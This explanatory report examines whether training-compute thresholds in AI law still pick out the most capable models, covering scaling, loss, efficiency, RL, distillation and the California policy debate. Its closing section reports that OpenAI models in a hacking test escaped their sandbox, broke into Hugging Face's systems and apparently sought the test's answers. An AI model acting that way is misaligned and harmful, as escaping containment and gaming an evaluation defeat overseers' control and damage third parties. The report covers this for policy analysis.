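Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would succeed 61% of the time. On a task of 1,000 steps, the first model would almost never succeed.

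Scores on such tasks can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many examples. For instance, versions of GPT-3 were close to useless at three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that improvement looks gradual when each correct digit earns partial credit. This explains the jumps well but does not help a regulator much, because a model that completes a dangerous task is very different in practice from one that gets most of the steps right.

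When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming exercises. But on a test of whether a model judges a decision by its expected value or by its actual outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, while GPT-4 did very well.

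Training compute is a fair guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any one skill, including the dangerous ones that regulators worry about most. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) studied 11 model architectures over a 100,000-fold range of training compute. Owen's predictions for models with ten times more compute were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks.

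### Compute and scores across many models

The capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on its training method. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models. Within a family of models, which share a developer and a method, a general measure of capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Some families were more capable than others at the same compute.

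Meta's Llama models show the same pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scores here come from data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 96 |
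| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 115 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 129 |

*Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.*

Meta released the models in each generation together and trained them in much the same way, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. A tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 12 points in the first generation, 15 in the second and 8 in the third. The exact figures are uncertain, since the 90% range for Llama 3.1 8B runs from about 104 to 121. The index also has no natural unit, so going from 98 to 108 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 120 to 130.

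INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, scored 100 on the same index, about as high as Meta's early models trained with similar compute. INTELLECT-1 is newer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

Another measure of ability is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI has published a table of time horizons and estimates of training compute. The table has 15 usable entries, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, after excluding models whose compute Epoch could only infer from their scores.

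Across all 15 models, the correlation between compute and time horizon, both on logarithmic scales, is 0.84, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for much of that correlation, because they were far smaller and less capable than the rest. Among the 13 models released since 2023, the correlation is only 0.50. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP and has a time horizon of 2 minutes, while Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and has a time horizon of 54 minutes.

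Those two models came out 17 months apart, and the date explains much of the difference. With release date held fixed, the correlation between compute and horizon among the 13 models rises to 0.73. A model with ten times the compute of another released at the same time had a horizon about 2.3 times as long. A model released a year later with the same compute had a horizon about 3.6 times as long, so within this group, a year of progress in methods lengthened the horizon more than a tenfold increase in compute did.

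Thirteen models are too few for precise estimates, and two of DeepSeek's models are in the table twice, in original and updated versions. The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Still, in both this result and the Llama comparison, more compute helps when other things are equal.

### Faster progress since reasoning models

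In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models with RL to work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to models without reasoning and another to reasoning models, using only models that had the highest score in their group when they came out. The 10 models without reasoning run from GPT-4, which scored 126, to GPT-4.5, which scored 138. The 13 reasoning models run from o1-mini, which scored 137, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June 2026. In September 2024 the reasoning line started nearly 5 points above the other, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the rate of the models without reasoning.

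An earlier Epoch AI analysis used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, without sorting them into groups. It found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15, and dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. However, the method required the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would probably pull the meeting point earlier. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the added complexity.

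Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, so it is not specific to this index. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because developers have not focused their RL training on tasks like that.

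It is hard to tell which change caused the acceleration, because around the same time developers used more RL, trained models to reason in writing, and let them use more compute when answering. Faster growth in training compute is a less likely cause, since Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of fivefold a year to the whole period since 2020.

The average also hides differences between companies. In the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people attributed this to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later. If so, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding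 up twice.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5

Pretraining loss followed a very different path. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki published them on 22 November 2026, partly in the hope that developers would adopt loss as a shared basis for safety limits. OpenAI measured all the models on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of training.

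Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.07 would take about three years at the old rate and takes about five months at the new one.

The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's full range as roughly four to ten.

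GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

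OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer models use fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss goes up even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, the curve before 2026 would look flatter than it was, and the recent acceleration would look larger. The change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a drop in 2026.

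### More compute or better methods?

OpenAI plotted loss against release date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether the newer models fall below the old scaling curve. If they do, OpenAI found better methods, because the same compute now gives a lower loss. If they are still on the curve, OpenAI simply trained larger models. OpenAI has not published the compute.

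One plausible explanation combines better methods with more compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the saved-up improvements all at once, and then used its spare chips for a series of larger training runs.

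gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It matters for forecasting because a company can only use up a backlog once. If gw is right, loss should soon start falling more slowly again. If the drop comes from a lasting increase in the speed of research, for example because AI systems now do much of the work, it could continue.

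Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who says a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, rather than from having more of it.

"Better methods" can also mean better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training texts differed, they could not compare the models by loss and instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The largest model used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the state-law threshold,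 so the split between data and recipes may be different at the frontier.

Anthropic's loss curve followed on 4 December, published by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws. According to METR's update, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account of a problem particular to OpenAI. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

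Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration in 2026. By the start of September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score. If lower loss led directly to more ability, OpenAI's largest recorded fall in loss should have been visible in its scores.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmarks set no limit on how much it writes before answering. Models also differ in how well they use that writing. A model can therefore improve its scores by reasoning better with no change in loss, as OpenAI's models did in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, more of the improvement may have come from pretraining and less from better use of writing before answering. Scores would then rise at about the same rate as before.

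The idea that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable is still a hypothesis, but Kaplan (2026) agrees with it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But large-scale RL has produced big gains in capability, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

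## Why do models trained with similar compute differ so much?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed this on 4 December 2026. He added that many took far less and that people often overestimate the compute Anthropic needs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

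xAI used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 in early 2025. Some Claude models used less than a quarter of that compute and still advanced the frontier in 2026, so they are more capable than Grok 3.

Models trained with similar compute can differ for several reasons. Pretraining methods and data have improved, and developers do more reinforcement learning (RL). Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and let models reason for longer before they answer. A few of these practices add almost nothing to the count of training compute.

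### What Anthropic left out

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or list the models below 10^26. The statement also covers only released models, while Anthropic's new loss chart includes three internal ones from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released.

Anthropic has not publicly explained how it counted compute either. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL, as backslashN notes, but other counting choices could change the total. Anthropic may have made some releases by continuing to train an older model, and it has not said whether it counted the older model's compute. It also has not said whether it counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger teacher model.

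Outsiders can only guess which models are above the line. Vladimir Nesov's guesses, in a comment on backslashN's thread, are among the more detailed:

| Claude models | Nesov's guess |
|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably above |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below |

The disclosure led Nesov to revise an earlier estimate of the training compute for the Opus 4 models. The old estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula. The new one assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old figure. Both are attempts to find a model size that fits Anthropic's prices and plausible profit margins.

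### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs half as much compute as an old one to reach the same pretraining loss, it is twice as efficient.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses a more exact version called the compute-equivalent gain. If training a model with the old method takes C operations, and the new method can match that model with C / f operations, the gain is f. The paper lets f depend on C because a method can save more in a large training run than in a small one.

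Effective compute combines efficiency with the number of operations:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

A training run that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2024 has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms. Legal compute thresholds apply only to the 5 × 10^25 FLOP actually used.

Suppose that efficiency triples each year. In two years it will have grown ninefold, so a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP run with

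10^26 / 3² = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is barely above the EU's threshold. Today a developer needs about 11,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP within nine months. In two years, about 1,200 would be enough to train an equally good model. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
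| 2.5-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

*Training compute, in FLOP, that would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today.*

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers estimate the rate in three main ways, and get answers that range from about twofold to tenfold a year.

The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of published language models and calculated how much less compute the later ones needed for the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues report that this gain was 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. But newer models were also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would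 lower the rate to about twofold a year.

Researchers can avoid this problem with controlled experiments, in which they train small models with old and new methods and compare the results directly. Patel and Han's experiments with data and training recipes, described in the previous section, suggest an improvement of slightly less than twofold a year. The drawback is that these experiments are all run at a tiny scale.

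AI companies can do better, because they know how their own methods perform in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they do it roughly like this, using invented numbers:

1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP.
2. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and new methods.
3. It uses the 2025 scaling curve to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. Suppose the answer is 10^26 FLOP.
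4. It divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25, for a gain of 3.3.

Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and suspects that companies calculate them this way. No company has published the data, but Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute.

Epoch AI's work on the best length for a training run assumes that efficiency triples each year, a reasonable middle figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how much this rate can matter. It simulates whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips. They could in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than every other input combined.

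The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly with the help of AI.

All these rates mostly describe pretraining and would be higher if they included RL and reasoning. In the previous section's comparison of METR time horizons, a year of progress lengthened the horizon by the same amount as using about 35 times more compute, though that figure is based on only 13 models.

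### Improvements that need scale

Many of the biggest improvements save little compute in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found this by training small models with old and new designs. They mainly compared the transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues at larger scales, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the training scale of 2017 and over 350-fold at that of 2023.

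Most later improvements, such as better optimisers and better ways of marking the order of tokens, were far smaller. Each usually saved less than half the compute and helped about equally at every scale the team tested. The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was the 2022 shift to smaller models trained on more text. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

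Gains also overlap, so multiplying them can overstate the total. The effects of the separate changes the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but using all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's 44-fold total could be too high for the same reason, since it assumes that the gains from data and recipes multiply.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is the baseline. Efficiency relative to the LSTM keeps rising as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new, but it would have risen much less relative to an early transformer. Large developers also benefit most, because only they train models at a scale where some of these methods help.

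The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 are long extrapolations. Davidson accepts that improvements depend on scale but doubts that this distorts the companies' own figures much, because the companies probably measure progress every few months and compute does not grow enormously in that time. To remove the distortion, a company could test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. In Davidson's example, this lowers the yearly gain from 3.3 to 2.5.

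If the compute needed to match a given model falls 2.5-fold a year, matching today's 10^26 FLOP run in two years would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25. The correction would be larger for a developer using 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, because the newest methods may hardly help at that scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts after pretraining, so pretraining loss can't reflect what the model learns from it. The pretrained model may already have the knowledge, but RL rewards the attempts that use it well.

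Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | As above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | 140 |
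| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

*Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so only models from the same company can be compared.*

The three Sonnets came out within about eight months, and the last scored 10 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, unlike GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Among Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of 8 to 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If the two indexes are comparable, gaining 22 points through pretraining alone would have taken roughly 30 to 600 times the compute.

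GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its abilities but no maximum. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

RL does use compute, however, and it counts towards the legal thresholds. How much it separates ability from training compute depends on its share of the total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and starts with an RL stage 1% as large, about the normal share in 2024:

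| RL compute | Total compute | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.05 × 10^25 FLOP | – |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 9% |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 82% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute would barely change the total, while the third would multiply it by more than five. If each increase brings a similar gain in ability, the early gains took little extra compute, but later ones will take about as much as a much larger pretraining run. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 would then be a one-off. There are no public figures for RL's share of the total, so it is unclear how far down the table developers have moved.

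### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning uses extra compute each time it answers a question, and that compute doesn't count as training compute. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. An H100 running at 40% utilisation could do that many operations in under two seconds, though generating the text usually takes longer.

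The gains in the Kaplan data combine the effects of RL and longer reasoning, since o1 and o3 both reason before they answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing only how long a finished 32-billion-parameter model reasoned. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software added "Wait", which usually made it continue and check its work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, rose from 50% to 57%.

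The exam has 30 questions, so the improvement amounts to two more correct answers. Making the model continue repeatedly eventually stopped helping. The model's parameters, and therefore its training compute, were the same throughout. A user with a large budget can also have a model try a problem many times and pick the best attempt, which works especially well when a computer can check the answer.

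Two people can get different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they are willing to spend per question. A developer may run benchmarks with much more reasoning per question than an ordinary user would pay for, and a determined user might use more than the developer tested.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from good solutions that a more capable "teacher" model has already found, so it does not have to discover them by trial and error. The student's compute total usually excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

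The model in *s1* acquired most of its mathematical skill this way. It began as an Alibaba model that scored 27% on the same exam. Muennighoff and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, which raised its score to 50% before they extended its reasoning. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The original model's pretraining took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

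DeepSeek compared distillation with RL in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model with large-scale RL and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with the help of R1. The RL version scored 47% on the AIME, and the distilled version scored 73%.

Distillation might also explain some of Anthropic's totals. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 could have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, but this is speculation, since Anthropic has not described how it trained Opus 4.8. If a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^25, the student's official total is 5 × 10^25, even though the student would have been worse without the teacher.

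*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected benchmark results for over 5,000 openly available models and tracked the model size needed to average a given score on six tests. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Distillation is probably one cause, but the data do not separate its effect from those of better pretraining or other methods.

Training compute may have fallen by less than model size, because developers often train small models on far more text per parameter. The scores may also overstate some small models' abilities, since developers can tune a model for well-known tests. Puri acknowledges this but also cites studies with human participants. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

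### Better data

A token of spam adds as much to training compute as a token of a good textbook. If half of a dataset teaches the model nothing, removing that half cuts the training compute in half without making the model worse. Developers also remove duplicates, choose a better mix of subjects, and have other models rewrite or generate text.

Patel and Han found a 12-fold saving from better text collections, which comes to about 1.5-fold a year from data alone. Gundlach and colleagues gathered estimates from other research that put the gain from selecting data at threefold at most, and they considered these too uncertain to include in their totals.

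The two estimates cover different periods and kinds of improvement, so they don't directly contradict each other. They also measure different things. Patel and Han used benchmark scores, which can rise when the training text contains more material that resembles the tests.

Companies treat their data as a trade secret, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between two frontier models comes from data. Two developers could use the same architecture, number of parameters and number of tokens, report identical training compute, and still end up with quite different models.

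### Total compute and the size of one run

Compute still matters, because better methods also raise what large training runs can do. If efficiency triples for everyone, the effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run and a 10^27 FLOP run both triple, and the larger run still has a hundred times as much. The gap widens when an improvement helps larger runs more. Davidson illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which might be 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A 100,000-fold lead in compute would then become a lead of more than 360,000-fold in effective compute.

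Developers also need compute to find better methods. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why this could hold back researchers with small budgets for experiments. A method that helps only in large runs will look useless in small ones, so developers have to test it at a fairly large scale. If a company plans a run of 10^26 FLOP and tests 50 ideas at a hundredth of that size, the tests take 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the final model's training compute does not include.

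How tightly compute limits research is uncertain. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers the possibility that finding better algorithms requires fast-growing computing power, one of the main objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. Researchers might partly avoid this problem by using small experiments to predict which ideas will work in large runs.

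Still, a developer's total compute may be a better guide to its progress than the size of any one run. OpenAI appears to use less than a quarter of its compute for final training runs, and more for experiments than for those runs. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, whose 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would use less than 3% of that, and Colossus 1 is one of several sites the company uses. Even if Anthropic's models need surprisingly little compute, the company had a great deal available for developing and testing the methods behind them.

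A company's total compute is also an imperfect predictor of its models' abilities. Much of a large developer's compute serves customers, and competitors can copy its published methods or distil from its models without paying for the original experiments. SpaceXAI owns the largest data centre and has the largest training run with a public estimate, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of September 2026. No public study seems to compare developers' total compute with their models' abilities over time.

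## Do compute thresholds still pick out the models that matter?

The 10^26 threshold now misses some of the most capable models, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it. A threshold of 10^25 would include more of them. But any fixed number becomes less accurate as training methods improve, and the measures that track ability more closely are harder to check or come too late to give warning.

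### The case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available way to decide which models deserve a regulator's attention. They did not think it measures danger well. Their case rests mostly on its practical advantages:

- A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. The company then knows which rules will apply, and the regulator hears about a model before anyone can use it.
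- Outsiders can check it. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works.
- With a given method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which also lowers the risk.
- It tracks cost. A university or start-up that cannot pay for a very large run never has to deal with the rule.

Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer above it would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which precautions it must take. A regulator could demand some precautions from the start, but should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

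A compute threshold can impose some unnecessary testing and paperwork on the developer of a harmless model that used a lot of compute. It is much worse if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the regulator may never look at it. Heim and Koessler accept that this will sometimes happen and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued the opposite the same year. She said the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a number written into law will soon be out of date. Small new models often beat large old ones, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also objected that the US order exempted every existing model and so did nothing about harm from models already in use.

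California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. If regulators use compute only to decide who has to report and run tests, it does not need to match risk closely. They also expect better methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, which would give regulators time to adjust.

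That is a good answer to the charge that compute is a crude measure, but it is less convincing if the filter misses the models it is supposed to catch. Evidence since 2024 has increasingly supported Hooker's view. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the upper end of that range, a developer could gain more than the tenfold difference between the EU and state thresholds with almost no change in the official compute count.

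They also wrote that regulators should add other measures if compute became a worse guide to risk. Compute has become a worse guide, even though the scaling laws for pretraining seem to have held up.

It isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better methods let a given amount of compute produce a more capable model each year, which is a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold and the regulator has more of them to supervise, so there is also a case for raising it, and experience could strengthen that case by showing that models of a certain size are fairly safe. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

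### The 2025 California report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a position between the two sides. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing what to measure. A rule about harm after release, for example, might count a model's users instead of its FLOP.

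According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, the report proposes keeping compute as an easy first screen and adding early risk evaluations and evidence of a model's effects in use. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the law to include a way to change the threshold and, if necessary, replace compute with another measure.

In comments on a draft, the legal research organisation LawAI warned that a threshold could cover models that don't need attention, miss others that do, or both. It also predicted that California's legislators would leave out any way of updating the threshold unless somebody fought for one.

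As of July 2025, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Under the final law, only the legislature can change the definition.

### The Hugging Face incident

In an incident that became public in July 2026, OpenAI models were taking an internal hacking test with their usual safeguards reduced. They escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used repository for AI models and tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

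Many people saw this as the first real test of California's law, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it, and accounts differ on why.

In the 4 December statement about Claude's training compute, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the compute threshold, and cited a California review as finding that the 10^26 threshold alone had kept the incident out of scope. The review is presumably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

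KQED says the law didn't cover the hack because of the law's definition of a reportable incident. A developer must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports the state's view that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

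More than one of these explanations can be right. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, and neither seems to have a public compute figure. If they all took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they were not frontier models under the law, and nothing they did was reportable. If any of them took more, the incident still had to fit the narrow definition to be reportable. On KQED's reading it did not, so a lower compute threshold would have made no difference by itself.

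The incident also shows an advantage of compute over measures such as sales or number of users. One of the models had no customers yet, so a rule based on its use could not have covered it, whereas a rule based on training compute applies as soon as the model exists.

California's review recommends much more than changing the compute threshold. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

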